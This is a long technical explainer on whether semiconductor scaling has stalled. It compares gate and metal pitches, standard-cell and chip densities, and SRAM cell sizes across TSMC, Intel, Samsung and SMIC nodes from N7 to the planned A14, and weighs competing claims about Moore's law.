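# Has semiconductor scaling stalled, and how long does a smaller node take to reach mass production?

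## What a process node is and what a stall would mean

Semiconductor scaling means making the parts of a computer chip smaller so that more fit on the same area of silicon. Chipmakers do this in steps called process nodes. Each node is a generation of manufacturing technology with its own equipment, materials and layout rules, and a name such as "7 nm", N3 or 18A. The journalist Samuel Moore writes in *The Node Is Nonsense* that the length and width of a transistor shrank roughly a thousandfold between 1971, when Intel released its 4004 microprocessor, and about 2020. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 15-million-fold. A thousandfold cut in length and width makes room for only a million times as many transistors, so larger chips and tighter layouts must account for the other factor of 15.

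Artificial intelligence has made the pace of this shrinking a practical question again. In the 1980s and 1990s, the supply of computing power grew exponentially and people looked for ways to use it. Now, as Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* points out, demand is growing exponentially and it is unclear whether supply can keep up.

### How factories make chips, and who makes the best ones

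A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. Current flows between two contacts through a channel of silicon, and the voltage on a metal electrode called the gate turns that current on or off. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. Logic circuits, which do the computing, consist of these switches and the wires between them. SRAM, the fast memory on the same chip, usually uses six transistors per bit. DRAM, the main memory on separate chips, uses one transistor and one capacitor per bit. The capacitor holds the bit as electric charge, which leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it periodically.

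For decades the channel lay flat in the surface of the silicon. When engineers could no longer shrink flat transistors, they turned the channel on edge, so it stood up like a fin with the gate on three sides. Intel adopted this design, called the FinFET, in 2011. The newest nodes use nanosheets, thin ribbons of silicon that the gate surrounds completely.

Factories make these structures on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, the photoresist. Developing the coating turns the pattern into a stencil for the next step. Factories repeat this layer by layer, first for the transistors and then for more than a dozen layers of metal wiring above them.

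The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Engineers measure fineness by pitch, the distance from one repeated feature (a gate or a wire) to the next. Through the 2010s the industry printed with ultraviolet light of 193 nm, which can reach a pitch of about 80 nm in one exposure, according to the chip-design software company Cadence. To go finer, a factory can build thin walls along both sides of each printed line and then remove the line, which leaves two lines in place of one. Doing this twice leaves four. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open a phone chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and concluded that the factory had started with a pitch of 128 nm and doubled the lines twice to make fins about 32 nm apart. Each extra step adds cost and a chance of error. The alternative is extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV),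 which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, which cost more than $100 million each.

Few firms can still afford to compete at the leading edge. WikiChip's *Technology Node* lists more than twenty companies with a leading-edge logic factory at the 180 nm node of about 1999, and three by 2020: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. SMIC, which export controls cut off from EUV, is some way behind. The leading DRAM makers are Samsung, SK hynix (also South Korean) and the American firm Micron. With so few makers, a delay at one company can look like a slowdown of the whole technology, and much of the evidence on progress comes from companies trying to sell their own nodes.

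### The arithmetic of a classical node

If every length on a chip shrinks to 0.7 of its former value, each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its former area, so about twice as many fit in the same space.

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), an industry-wide forecasting effort that has since ended, used this ratio to define a node. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) defined a new node as a reduction of the smallest metal half-pitch in the industry to about 0.7 times its previous value. Half-pitch is half the distance from one wire to the next. DRAM had the tightest wires at the time, so its half-pitch was the one used. Multiplying repeatedly by 0.7, with some rounding, gives the familiar node names: 180, 130, 90, 65, 45, 32, 22.

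If T is the number of years between nodes, lengths change by 0.5^(1/(2T)) − 1 each year. They fall by 15.9% a year with a new node every two years, and by 10.9% with one every three. The number of transistors per square millimetre grows by about 41% and 26% a year, respectively. Experts expected three years per node in the American roadmap of 1994, but the industry took two in the years that followed.

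Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors per chip. In 1965, when a chip could economically hold only about 50 transistors, Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number was doubling at regular intervals. The industry then organised itself to keep his observation true. ITRS gives the interval as 1.5 to 2 years and adds a corollary that manufacturers had to cut the cost of each transistor or bit by 29% a year, or half every two years, to stay competitive. Because the law concerns transistors per chip, a bigger chip can satisfy it without smaller transistors. People also use the phrase more loosely for growth in computing power or technical change in general, but neither shows whether transistors are still getting smaller.

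Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, explains why shrinking transistors once made chips faster as well as denser. If every length and the supply voltage are multiplied by 0.7, a transistor's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) also falls to 0.7 of its old value, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power use is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half, of what it was. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each using half the power, so the chip runs faster without getting hotter.

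Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. Voltages no longer fell in proportion to transistor lengths, leakage currents grew, and heat became the limit on speed. Transistors kept shrinking, so this breakdown is not evidence of a stall in the sense that matters here, although it did mean that each later shrink improved performance less than earlier ones had.

### How node names lost their lengths

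In the early decades, a node's name gave the approximate size of its features. A 1 µm process had transistor gates about 1 µm long and wires of similar size, because the same lithography printed both. In the 1990s, processor makers shortened the gate faster than anything else to gain speed, so for a time the names understated progress in gate length. WikiChip lists a gate length of 0.20 µm for Intel's 0.25 µm process of 1997. At the "130 nm" node, gates were 70 nm long.

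By 2003 the confusion was bad enough for the ITRS roadmap committee to investigate. Logic makers were announcing "90 nm" production while the half-pitch of their wires was 110 to 120 nm. After talking to the manufacturers, the committee found that they were averaging the half-pitch with the printed length of the gate. This is consistent with the roadmap's figure of 65 nm for printed gates that year, since the average of 65 and 115 is 90. The committee introduced its own label, "hp90", for nodes that met the half-pitch definition, but the companies kept using their own numbers.

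The FinFET ended what connection remained between a node's name and the size of features on the chip. Intel's 22 nm process had 26 nm gates, a 40 nm half-pitch and 8 nm wide fins, but nothing on the chip measured 22 nm. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who led the roadmap, told Samuel Moore that the number "had by then absolutely no meaning". Node names are also inconsistent between companies. WikiChip treats Intel's 10 nm as the equivalent of other makers' 7 nm.

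Two physical lengths describe a process better than its name does. The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the metal pitch is the distance between neighbouring wires at their tightest. Their product approximates the smallest area a transistor can occupy. Intel's 18A, named for 18 ångströms or 1.8 nm, has a metal pitch of 32 nm and a gate pitch of 50 nm, about 28 times the length in its name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025). TSMC's first "3 nm" process has a gate pitch of 45 nm, which WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) called the tightest reported at the time.

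Even pitch figures need careful interpretation. Ahmad and Wagner give 36 nm, not 32 nm, as the tightest metal pitch in Panther Lake, the first processor Intel sells on 18A. Both figures can be right, because a designer doesn't have to use the finest wires a process allows.

### Four things "stalled" can mean

In the most literal sense, a stall means that the pitches stop shrinking. Soft Machines plots gate pitch times metal pitch for every node since 1994. The implied density doubled every 2.2 years up to 2002. The pace then slowed a little, the FinFET kept the trend going for another decade or so, and the curve had levelled off markedly by the "2 nm" node. The essay concludes that Moore's law in its strict sense "has run its course". That is a fair reading of the pitches, though the points after 2017 come from editions of an industry roadmap rather than measurements of finished chips. The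 argument is weaker for transistor density, because the two pitches alone do not determine how many transistors a designer can fit in a given area.

Transistor density can keep rising after the pitches stop shrinking. Designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks of transistors in rows of fixed height, and they can shorten the rows by using fewer fins, moving a contact or taking wires out of the way. A stall in this second sense means that transistors per square millimetre stop increasing. A claim of such a stall also has to specify the type of circuit. Dick James notes in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that TSMC's N3 cut the gate pitch by 6 nm from its predecessor, N5, but the SRAM cells in N3E, the cheaper version of N3, are no smaller than those in N5.

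A third meaning of a stall is that the cost per transistor stops falling, which may be all a buyer cares about. That cost is the price of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new node doubles both the density and the wafer price, transistors have become smaller but not cheaper. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) declared Moore's law dead in this sense while TSMC was putting a denser node into production.

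In the fourth meaning, each node may still deliver a full step, but the interval between nodes grows. TSMC scheduled N3 for the second half of 2022, a slightly longer cycle than earlier ones, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Its successor, the 2 nm process, entered mass production in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). That interval is about three years, compared with two in the classical period.

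Strictly, a stall means zero growth, but many people use the word for growth far below the old trend. If each new node raised density by 30% and nodes arrived every three years, density would grow by about 9% a year. That is far below the historical 41%, but density would still double in about eight years. A forecast about a stall therefore has to specify the quantity, the period and the growth rate that would count as a stall.

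Intel's move from the Intel 3 node to 18A shows how much the results of the tests can differ. The figures come from Tom's Hardware and are for the denser of the two cell libraries in each node; the products and percentages are calculated from them.

| Measure | Intel 3 | Intel 18A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 50 nm | 50 nm | none |
| Metal pitch | 30 nm | 32 nm | +7% |
| Gate pitch × metal pitch | 1,500 nm² | 1,600 nm² | +7% |
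| Cell height | 210 nm | 160 nm | −24% |
| Gate pitch × cell height | 10,500 nm² | 8,000 nm² | −24% |

18A's pitches are slightly larger than Intel 3's, but Intel (2026) reports 1.3 times the chip density. The cell heights give a similar ratio, since 10,500 divided by 8,000 is 1.31. Part of the gain comes from moving the power wires to the back of the wafer (backside power delivery), which left more room for signals at the front. Cells are now five wire pitches tall instead of seven. The node's timing is also good, with volume manufacturing planned for the second half of 2025, after mid-2024 for Intel 3.

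Cost is harder to judge because Intel's brief, which is written for prospective customers, gives no cost per transistor. The more widely spaced wires let Intel print its lowest metal layers with single exposures, and the company reports up to 44% fewer masks at two of them. That saving helps pay for the extra metal on the back.

SMIC's N+3, the process used to make the phone chip that Ahmad and Wagner took apart, has wires 32.5 nm apart, closer together than those in Panther Lake, but it fits fewer transistors in the same area. Its gate pitch is 57 nm and its cells are 228 nm tall. Multiplying the two gives about 13,000 nm², compared with 8,000 nm² for 18A, so N+3 fits roughly 38% fewer transistors. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (Luke James, 2026) reports the same shortfall from the teardown.

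## Measuring whether logic circuits are still shrinking

A forecaster can check whether logic is still shrinking by looking at the spacing of gates and wires, the area of standard cells, or the average density of a finished chip. Intel's 18A and SMIC's N+3 would have ranked as equals on wire spacing alone.

### Pitches, cells and finished chips

The simplest measure is the footprint, which is the gate pitch multiplied by the metal pitch. TSMC's N7 process has a gate pitch of 57 nm in its dense cells and a tightest metal pitch of 40 nm, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm, And The Snapdragon*, which gives a footprint of 2,280 nm². TSMC did not publish the dimensions of N5, but *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, from Angstronomics, used electron microscope images of an Apple processor to measure pitches of 51 nm and 28 nm, for a footprint of 1,428 nm². For N3E, the 3 nm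 version meant for most customers, WikiChip Fuse reports pitches of 48 nm and 23 nm, for a footprint of 1,104 nm².

By footprint, N5 is 1.60 times as dense as N7, and N3E is 1.29 times as dense as N5. By cell area, the ratios are 1.52 and 1.57. N5's finest wires are 30% closer together than N7's, but its cells are only 12.5% shorter, partly because TSMC ran five signal wires through each cell instead of four. From N5 to N3E, wire spacing shrank less than it had from N7 to N5, but the cells shrank more. Footprint is a good measure of progress in printing fine patterns but a poor measure of how many transistors a designer can place.

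Cell density comes closer to that. The usual formula, which Mark Bohr of Intel promoted, uses two common cells. A two-input NAND gate, one of the simplest logic circuits, has four transistors. A scan flip-flop, which holds one bit between ticks of the clock, has about 32. The formula weights them 60 to 40:

Density = 0.6 × (4 ÷ area of the NAND cell) + 0.4 × (32 ÷ area of the flip-flop cell)

In most recent processes, the NAND cell is three gate pitches wide and the flip-flop is 19. N5 has a gate pitch of 51 nm and its dense cells are 210 nm tall, so each gate pitch of cell width takes up 10,710 nm². The NAND cell alone would give 124 million transistors per square millimetre and the flip-flop alone 157 million, with a weighted average of 138 million.

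This formula covers only two kinds of logic cell. It leaves out SRAM, analog circuits, and the gaps designers leave in the rows when the wires above get too crowded. It also doesn't account for speed. The densest cells are too slow for some circuits, which need taller cells with more fins. The density of those faster cells rose from about 65 million transistors per mm² on N7 to 92 million on N5 and 124 million on N3E, a factor of 1.9, compared with 2.4 for the densest cells over the same nodes.

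TSMC instead measures logic density by laying out a complete processor core, the Arm Cortex-A72, on the old and new nodes and comparing the areas. This captures the effects of wiring, but the same core can be laid out to be small and slow or large and fast, and TSMC chooses which versions to compare. TSMC claimed that N5 was about 1.8 times as dense as N7, while Angstronomics found 1.52 times from the measured cells.

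Finished chips provide the strongest evidence, since anyone can divide the number of transistors by the area. Apple's A14 processor of 2020 (unrelated to TSMC's later A14 process) was the first N5 chip. It has 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 mm², or 134 million per mm², which is close to the cell density. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from the same family of nodes, has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm², or about 98 million per mm². The densities differ because the two designs contain different mixtures of dense logic, fast logic, memory and analog circuits.

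Design changes can also hide a new process's effect on chip size. When Apple moved from the first version of TSMC's 3 nm process to the less dense N3E, its phone processor stayed about the same size. TechInsights' *Apple iPhone News* attributes this to redesigned blocks.

Foundries, the companies that manufacture chips for others, often publish a chip density that they calculate rather than measure. TSMC's version assumes a chip with 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*. If logic became 1.2 times as dense and nothing else changed, the logic on a 100 mm² chip would shrink from 50 mm² to about 42 mm² and the whole chip would shrink to about 92 mm², so chip density would rise by only 9%. TSMC says N2P, a faster version of N2, has 1.2 times the logic density of N3E and 1.15 times the chip density,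 so the combined area of the memory and analog parts must also have shrunk by about 9%.

### The record from N7 to A14

The table below applies Bohr's formula to the densest cells in general use. N2P follows the same layout rules as N2, so the same logic density applies to both. The lower figure for N2 comes from a leak, and the upper one is N3E's density multiplied by the increase TSMC claims. Multiplying both N2 figures by 1.2 gives the A14 figures.

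| Node | Volume production | Gate pitch | Metal pitch | Cell density (million per mm²) | Maker's density claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 2018 | 57 nm | 40 nm | 91 | 3× N16 (logic) |
| TSMC N5 | 2020 | 51 nm | 28 nm | 138 | 1.8× N7 (logic) |
| TSMC N3E | 2023 | 48 nm | 23 nm | 216 | 1.6× N5 (logic) |
| TSMC N2 | late 2025 | probably 48 nm | unpublished | 236–259 | 1.2× N3E (logic), 1.15× (chip) |
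| TSMC A14 | 2028 (planned) | unpublished | unpublished | 283–310 | over 1.2× N2 (logic), about 1.2× (chip) |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | 50 nm | 32 nm | 184 | 1.3× Intel 3 (chip) |
| Samsung SF2 | 2025 | unpublished | unpublished | no figure on this basis | none found |

Cell density would grow 3.1- to 3.4-fold from N7 in 2018 to A14 in 2028. This is 12% to 13% a year, or a doubling about every six years. Doubling every two years would have required growth of 41% a year, or 32-fold over the decade.

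Most of the growth came early. Density rose by about 19% a year between N7 and N3E, but it rises by only 6% to 8% a year between N3E and A14, even if TSMC delivers A14 on time and as described. At that pace, density takes between nine and thirteen years to double. Chip density grows at a similar rate. Shilov's *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development* reports gains of about 30% from N5 to N3 and 15% from N3 to N2. With another 20% for A14, chip density grows 1.8-fold between 2020 and 2028, or just under 8% a year.

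TSMC calls A14 a full node. A full node traditionally doubled density, and A14's 20% gain is only about a quarter of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, but it is still a bigger step in chip density than N2 was. When TSMC announced the process, senior vice-president Kevin Zhang gave more exact figures of 1.23 times the logic density and at least 1.2 times the chip density, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (2025). TSMC also gives a gain of about 20% in its paper for a December 2026 conference, according to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026).

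The N2 row is the least certain among the nodes already in production. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, complained that TSMC's technical paper on the process contained only relative graphs and no pitches. Later that year, TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density Impacted by BSPDN* (2025) reported leaked densities of 236.17 million per mm² for N2, 184.21 million for 18A and 237.31 million for a planned process from the Japanese company Rapidus. It listed a cell height of 138 nm and a gate pitch of 45 nm for both N2 and the Rapidus process.

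The leaked densities appear to come from Bohr's formula. Intel's published dimensions for 18A, a cell height of 160 nm and a gate pitch of 50 nm, give exactly the leaked 184.21 million transistors per square millimetre. A cell 138 nm tall with a 45 nm gate pitch gives 237.31 million, the figure for Rapidus. A cell 130 nm tall with a 48 nm gate pitch gives 236.17 million, the figure for N2. A supplier's catalogue entry, Design & Reuse's *Ultra High Density, 5-track, 3nm channel length, 48nm poly pitch TSMC 2nm*, also lists 48 nm ("poly pitch" is another name for gate pitch). N2's gate pitch is therefore probably the same as N3E's, though only measurements of a finished chip can confirm this.

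Before either process reached the market, the analysis company TechInsights made much higher estimates, which Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* lists as 313 million for N2, 238 million for 18A and 231 million for Samsung's SF2. In Nenni's forum thread *2nm Leaked Logic Density Comparison from X (Rapidus TSMC, Intel Samsung)*, one participant suggested that TechInsights assumes the densest cells that are theoretically possible. This fits the N2 estimate, since the formula would give 262 million for an N3E cell with a single fin per transistor, which would be 117 nm tall, and TSMC's factor of 1.2 would raise that to 315 million. It does not explain the 18A estimate, which would need cells about 124 nm tall, but Intel's are 160 and 180 nm.

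The two sets of numbers differ by about 30%, but the gap between the companies is similar in both. N2 is 28% denser than 18A in the leak and 32% denser in TechInsights' estimates, which also put SF2 about 3% below 18A. Samsung began making SF2 around the middle of 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* says it is arguably a renamed version of the company's 3 nm process. If so, counting SF2 as a new node would credit Samsung with a shrink that was mainly a name change.

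### How density rises when the pitches barely move

A standard cell is a rectangle whose width is a whole number of gate pitches and whose height depends on how many wires and fins have to fit between its top and bottom edges. Chipmakers can therefore shrink a cell without finer printing, either by using fewer gate pitches or by making the cell shorter.

The first method accounts for a 19% increase in density from N7 to N5. In N7, two dummy gates separate each cell from its neighbour to stop current leaking between them. N5 needs only one, so the NAND cell is three gate pitches wide instead of four, and the flip-flop 19 instead of 20. At N7's dimensions, that change alone would have raised density from 91 to 108 million transistors per mm². The smaller gate pitch and shorter cells contributed another 28%, and the two gains multiply to give the full factor of 1.52.

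Engineers call this design-technology co-optimisation, because cell designers and process developers change the cells and the manufacturing process together. It involves trade-offs. For example, N5's single dummy gate needs an extra contact to the power supply, which made the cells taller than they would otherwise have been. Intel saved space in its Intel 4 process by narrowing the gap between the two complementary types of transistor in every cell. Angstronomics calculates 123 million transistors per mm² for Intel 4's three-fin cells and 92 million for N5's, even though N5 has finer wires.

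#### Fewer fins

A transistor with more fins carries more current, but the fins sit side by side, so adding fins makes the cell taller. As each fin improves, designers can use fewer of them. The dense cells of N7 and N5 have two fins per transistor. N3E also has one-fin cells, and designers can alternate rows of one-fin and two-fin cells, using the one-fin cells where speed matters less.

*IEDM 2022* (Jones, 2023) reports TSMC's density figures for N3E. It is 1.39 times as dense as N5 when every row has two fins, and 1.56 times as dense when two-fin rows alternate with one-fin rows. Removing a fin from every second row therefore increases density by 12% without changing the pitches.

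The method can go no further than one fin per transistor. Even a library of single-fin cells would be of limited use, because the transistors would be weak and the wires that connect them would still need room. Squeezing those wires closer together raises their resistance and slows the circuit.

#### Nanosheets

Nanosheets avoid part of this problem by stacking the channels vertically. Intel's 18A has four in each transistor, according to Tom's Hardware. Adding a sheet increases the current without making the cell taller in the layout. Designers can also choose the width of the sheets, whereas with fins they can only change the number.

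The gate pitch could also shrink. This distance has to fit the gate, the insulating spacers beside it and the contact to the next transistor. A gate that surrounds the channel on four sides controls the current better than one on three sides, so it can be shorter before the transistor starts to leak. But the spacers and contacts do not automatically shrink with the gate. Thinner spacers let neighbouring parts interfere electrically, and narrower contacts have more resistance.

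TSMC seems to have used its first nanosheets mainly to save power. Angstronomics had expected this, and compared it with TSMC's first FinFET process, which was also not much denser than the flat-transistor process before it. Changing the transistor's shape is risky, and shrinking everything in the same generation adds a second risk.

#### Power from the back

In a conventional chip, power wires run from the top of the metal layers down to the transistors, through the same space as the signal wires. They have to be thick to keep resistance low. With backside power delivery, the factory builds the transistors and signal wires, thins the wafer from behind, and connects the power through tiny vertical holes. The front then carries only signals, so cells can be shorter and designers can fill more of each row before the wiring gets too crowded.

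Intel reports that moving the power wiring to the back of the chip shrinks blocks of logic by 6% to 11%, depending on the power wiring it is compared with. Tom's Hardware attributes 8 to 10 percentage points of 18A's 30% density gain over Intel 3 to this change. The rest must come from nanosheets and other changes to the cells, since 18A's pitches are no tighter than Intel 3's.

TSMC's A16 offers a cleaner test because it is essentially N2P with backside power added, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026). Tom's Hardware lists its chip density gain as 7% to 10%. Two companies with different designs report almost the same benefit. Both figures come from the sellers, but a gain near 10% is more credible because the two figures agree.

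The main benefit may be better electrical performance rather than smaller area. Intel measured a tenfold reduction in the worst momentary drops in supply voltage, and Kwon (2026), in *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁*, reports that Samsung's version made circuits 8% faster or cut their power use by 15%. Phone chips gain less from it, and Jones had heard that mobile customers did not want to pay extra.

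Several of these savings, such as moving the power wires to the back of the chip or removing a dummy gate, can be made only once. They can keep density rising for some years after the pitches level off, but further gains will then need new ideas, such as stacking the two types of transistor vertically. A14 will help show whether the pitches are still shrinking. TSMC attributes A14's gains to "dimensional scaling" as well as cell design, and the first version has no backside power. If measurements of the first A14 chips show a gate pitch well below 48 nm, the levelling-off was partly a pause. If the gate pitch is still close to 48 nm, the gain will have come from finer wires or better cells.

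### Is Moore's law dead?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has argued for years that Moore's law is over. Bellamkonda's *The Death of Moore's Law and the Birth of the AI Factory* reports that Huang described the law as a doubling of price-performance every two years in a speech in Washington in October 2025. Huang tied his argument to the end of Dennard scaling. According to Futu News' recap, *Nvidia's market value reaches 5 trillion*, he accepts that the number of transistors will keep increasing, but says their speed and power efficiency are improving more slowly. On this view, further progress has to come from redesigning processors, networks and software together, as Nvidia does in the products it sells.

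In 2019, TSMC's *Moore's Law is not Dead* defined the law as a statement about density and argued that density could continue to improve. This does not directly contradict Huang's argument, since a process can fit in more transistors without making each one much faster or cheaper.

The company's more recent answers rely less on density. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC VP says 'I don’t care if Moore’s Law is alive or* reports that when asked whether Moore's Law was alive, Zhang said "I don't care", as long as the technology continued to improve. When Shilov asked directly about the shrinking density gains, Zhang replied that power efficiency was improving by about 30% per generation.

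TSMC's published claims are roughly consistent with that. N2 uses 30% less power than N3E at the same speed, or runs 15% faster at the same power. For A14, TSMC announced up to 30% less power or up to 15% more speed than N2. The paper for December 2026 gives ranges of 25% to 30% less power and 10% to 15% more speed. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports a smaller advantage over N2P, at 23% less power or 14% more speed, because N2P already improves on N2.

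Outsiders have trouble checking these power figures. Jones measured the bars in a graph that TSMC showed in its N2 presentation but left out of the final paper, and found a 55% improvement in power efficiency over N3. TSMC had announced 30%. Different definitions could explain part of the gap, since using 30% less power for the same work means doing 43% more work per watt.

Even taken at face value, the gains are well below those of the classical period. Under Dennard scaling, each new node cut a transistor's power by about 66% at the same speed, or let it run 1.4 times as fast. TSMC now offers about 30% less power or 15% more speed. Huang is right that speed and power gains have slowed, but density and efficiency still improve, as the foundries say.

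The measurements support the sceptics' view that density no longer doubles every two years. It is still growing, but by only 6% to 8% a year. Soft Machines reached a similar conclusion from footprints. TechInsights' *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* instead says that Moore's Law is dead because smaller transistors no longer reduce costs. Density measurements alone cannot confirm that claim.

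### Errors that distort the comparison

Reading node names as lengths produces the largest errors. If N3 and N2 were named for 3 nm and 2 nm features, N2 would be (3 ÷ 2)² = 2.25 times as dense as N3, but TSMC claims 1.2 times for logic. Going from "2 nm" to "1.4 nm" would double density, but TSMC again claims about 1.2 times. From N7 to N2, density calculated from the names would increase 12-fold, while cell density increased less than threefold.

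Mixing measures of density is harder to notice. Before anyone had measured N5, analysts commonly multiplied N7's cell density by TSMC's claimed gain of about 1.8 times. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* (2020) reached a similar figure, 171 million transistors per mm², from estimated pitches of 48 and 30 nm. The measured cells gave 138 million, so the early figure was 24% too high. Mixing measures can also make the result too low. Multiplying N5's cell density by the 30% gain in chip density gives 179 million for N3E, but its cell dimensions imply 216 million. The gain and the density it multiplies have to describe the same thing, whether that is a cell, a processor core or an assumed mixture of circuits.

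Planned figures are unreliable because they often change before customers can buy anything. TSMC presented a gate pitch of 45 nm for its first 3 nm process, then relaxed it to 48 nm in N3E, the version for most customers. Comparing the original 45 nm with 48 nm for N2 would suggest that gates had moved further apart, although N3E and N2 probably have the same spacing. TechInsights estimated 18A's density at 238 million transistors per square millimetre before Intel published the cell dimensions, which give 184 million. TSMC's density figure for A14 is still a target for 2028, and comparing it with chips already on sale makes the company's lead over Intel and Samsung look larger than it is.

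## Measuring whether SRAM and DRAM are still shrinking

Memory has shrunk less than logic. Between N5 and N2, the density of TSMC's logic cells rose by 70% to 90%, while its densest SRAM cell stayed at about 0.021 µm². DRAM cells are still shrinking, but slowly, and several researchers say that shrinking them no longer lowers the cost per bit.

### The six-transistor cell

An SRAM cell stores its bit in two inverters, two-transistor circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so one side of the cell stays at 1 and the other at 0 for as long as the power is on. Two more transistors, called access transistors, connect the two sides to a pair of wires called bitlines, which run the length of the column. A wire across the row, the wordline, switches the access transistors on and off.

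To read the cell, the memory charges both bitlines and turns on the wordline. The side that holds a 0 starts to drain its bitline, and an amplifier at the end of the column detects which voltage is falling. The current enters the cell through the access transistor and leaves through the inverter's pull-down transistor. If the access transistor is too strong, the voltage inside the cell rises far enough to flip the bit. IEEE's reference page *Sram Cells* says the pull-down transistor must be wider than the access transistor to prevent this.

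Writing needs a strong access transistor because, when a driver pulls one bitline to 0, the access transistor has to overpower the pull-up transistor holding that side of the cell at 1. The designer has to choose a strength low enough for safe reading and high enough for writing.

That balance depends on the transistors in a cell matching their design, and small transistors match it poorly. The voltage at which a transistor turns on, its threshold, depends partly on impurity atoms in the channel. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenYield*, note that a 20 nm transistor has only about 100 of them, so the position of each one matters. The spread in threshold voltage follows Pelgrom's law:

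σ = A ÷ √(W × L)

W and L are the width and length of the channel, and A is a constant for the process, which Shen and colleagues put at 2 to 4 mV·µm. If A is 3 mV·µm, a 100 by 100 nm transistor has a standard deviation of 30 mV. Shrinking both dimensions to 70 nm raises it to 43 mV. A shift of 30 mV can make a marginal cell fail.

A memory also has so many cells that even very rare failures matter. If each of N cells fails with probability P, the chance that all of them work is (1 − P)^N, or approximately e^(−NP). For a one-megabit block to work 90% of the time, P has to be about one in ten million. A processor with 50 megabytes of cache has about 420 million cells, so the same 90% would require a failure rate of about one in four billion. Spare rows and columns allow a higher failure rate, but they take up space.

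Logic tolerates mismatch better than SRAM does. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that every stage of a logic circuit restores the signal to a full 0 or 1, so small errors do not accumulate. A weak transistor usually makes a logic gate slower, but it can make an SRAM cell lose its bit. Logic transistors are also larger on average, and slides from IEEE (2008) attribute the wider spread of thresholds in SRAM to its transistors' smaller channels.

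### TSMC's cell from N7 to N2

The table gives the area of the densest SRAM cell on each node and, where available, the density of a complete memory block.

| Node | Volume production | Cell area | Block density (megabits per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 2018 | 0.027 µm² | not compared |
| TSMC N5 | 2020 | 0.021 µm² | not compared |
| TSMC N3 (first version) | 2022 | 0.0199 µm² | not compared |
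| TSMC N3E | 2023 | 0.021 µm² | about 34 |
| TSMC N2 | late 2025 | 0.021 µm² | 38.1 |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | 0.021 µm² | 38.1 |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 (planned) | below 0.017 µm² | higher than N2, no figure |

The first version of N3 had a 5% smaller SRAM cell, but TSMC gave up that gain in N3E. When TSMC disclosed this in December 2022, WikiChip Fuse wrote that SRAM scaling had "completely collapsed". Intel, whose cells started out larger, was still shrinking them at the time and matched TSMC's cell size with 18A.

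The cell's dimensions show that SRAM has gained little from finer wires. Chen's forum post *SRAM cell scaling* describes the cell as two gate pitches wide and, at TSMC, about six metal pitches tall. That height holds for N7, where dividing the cell's area of 27,000 nm² by two gate pitches of 57 nm gives 237 nm, or 5.9 metal pitches. The same calculation gives 206 nm, or 7.4 metal pitches, for N5 and 219 nm, or 9.5 metal pitches, for N3E. If SRAM uses the same gate pitch as the logic cells, its height has hardly changed since N5, even though TSMC moved the wires closer together.

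When logic shrinks and SRAM does not, SRAM takes up a growing share of the chip. WikiChip Fuse estimated the area of a hypothetical processor with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. On TSMC's older N16 process, the chip would cover 255 mm², with SRAM taking up 17.6%. On N5 it would cover 56 mm², with SRAM taking up 22.5%. On N3 the logic would shrink again but the SRAM would stay at 12.6 mm², nearly 30% of the 44 mm² chip.

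Designers can move part of the memory onto a separate chip. In 2022 the processor company AMD began bonding a cache chip on top of some of its processors. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*, an engineer at Cadence said that the larger caches can go on a chip from an older node, where each transistor costs less. Stacking is still expensive, so mainly high-end products use it.

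### Why memory blocks became denser at N2

Amplifiers, write drivers and decoders surround the cells in a memory block, so a designer can fit more bits into a square millimetre by shrinking these circuits or sharing them among more cells. TSMC's *Memory* reports a density of 38.1 megabits per mm² for N2, 1.1 times the previous node's, though the cell still measures 0.021 µm².

The two figures together show how much of the block the cells fill. TSMC describes its test block of 4,096 × 145 cells as 580 kb, so it counts a kilobit as 1,024 bits. On that basis, 38.1 megabits is about 40 million cells, which fill 84% of each square millimetre, up from about 76% on the previous node. This increase accounts for the whole gain in density.

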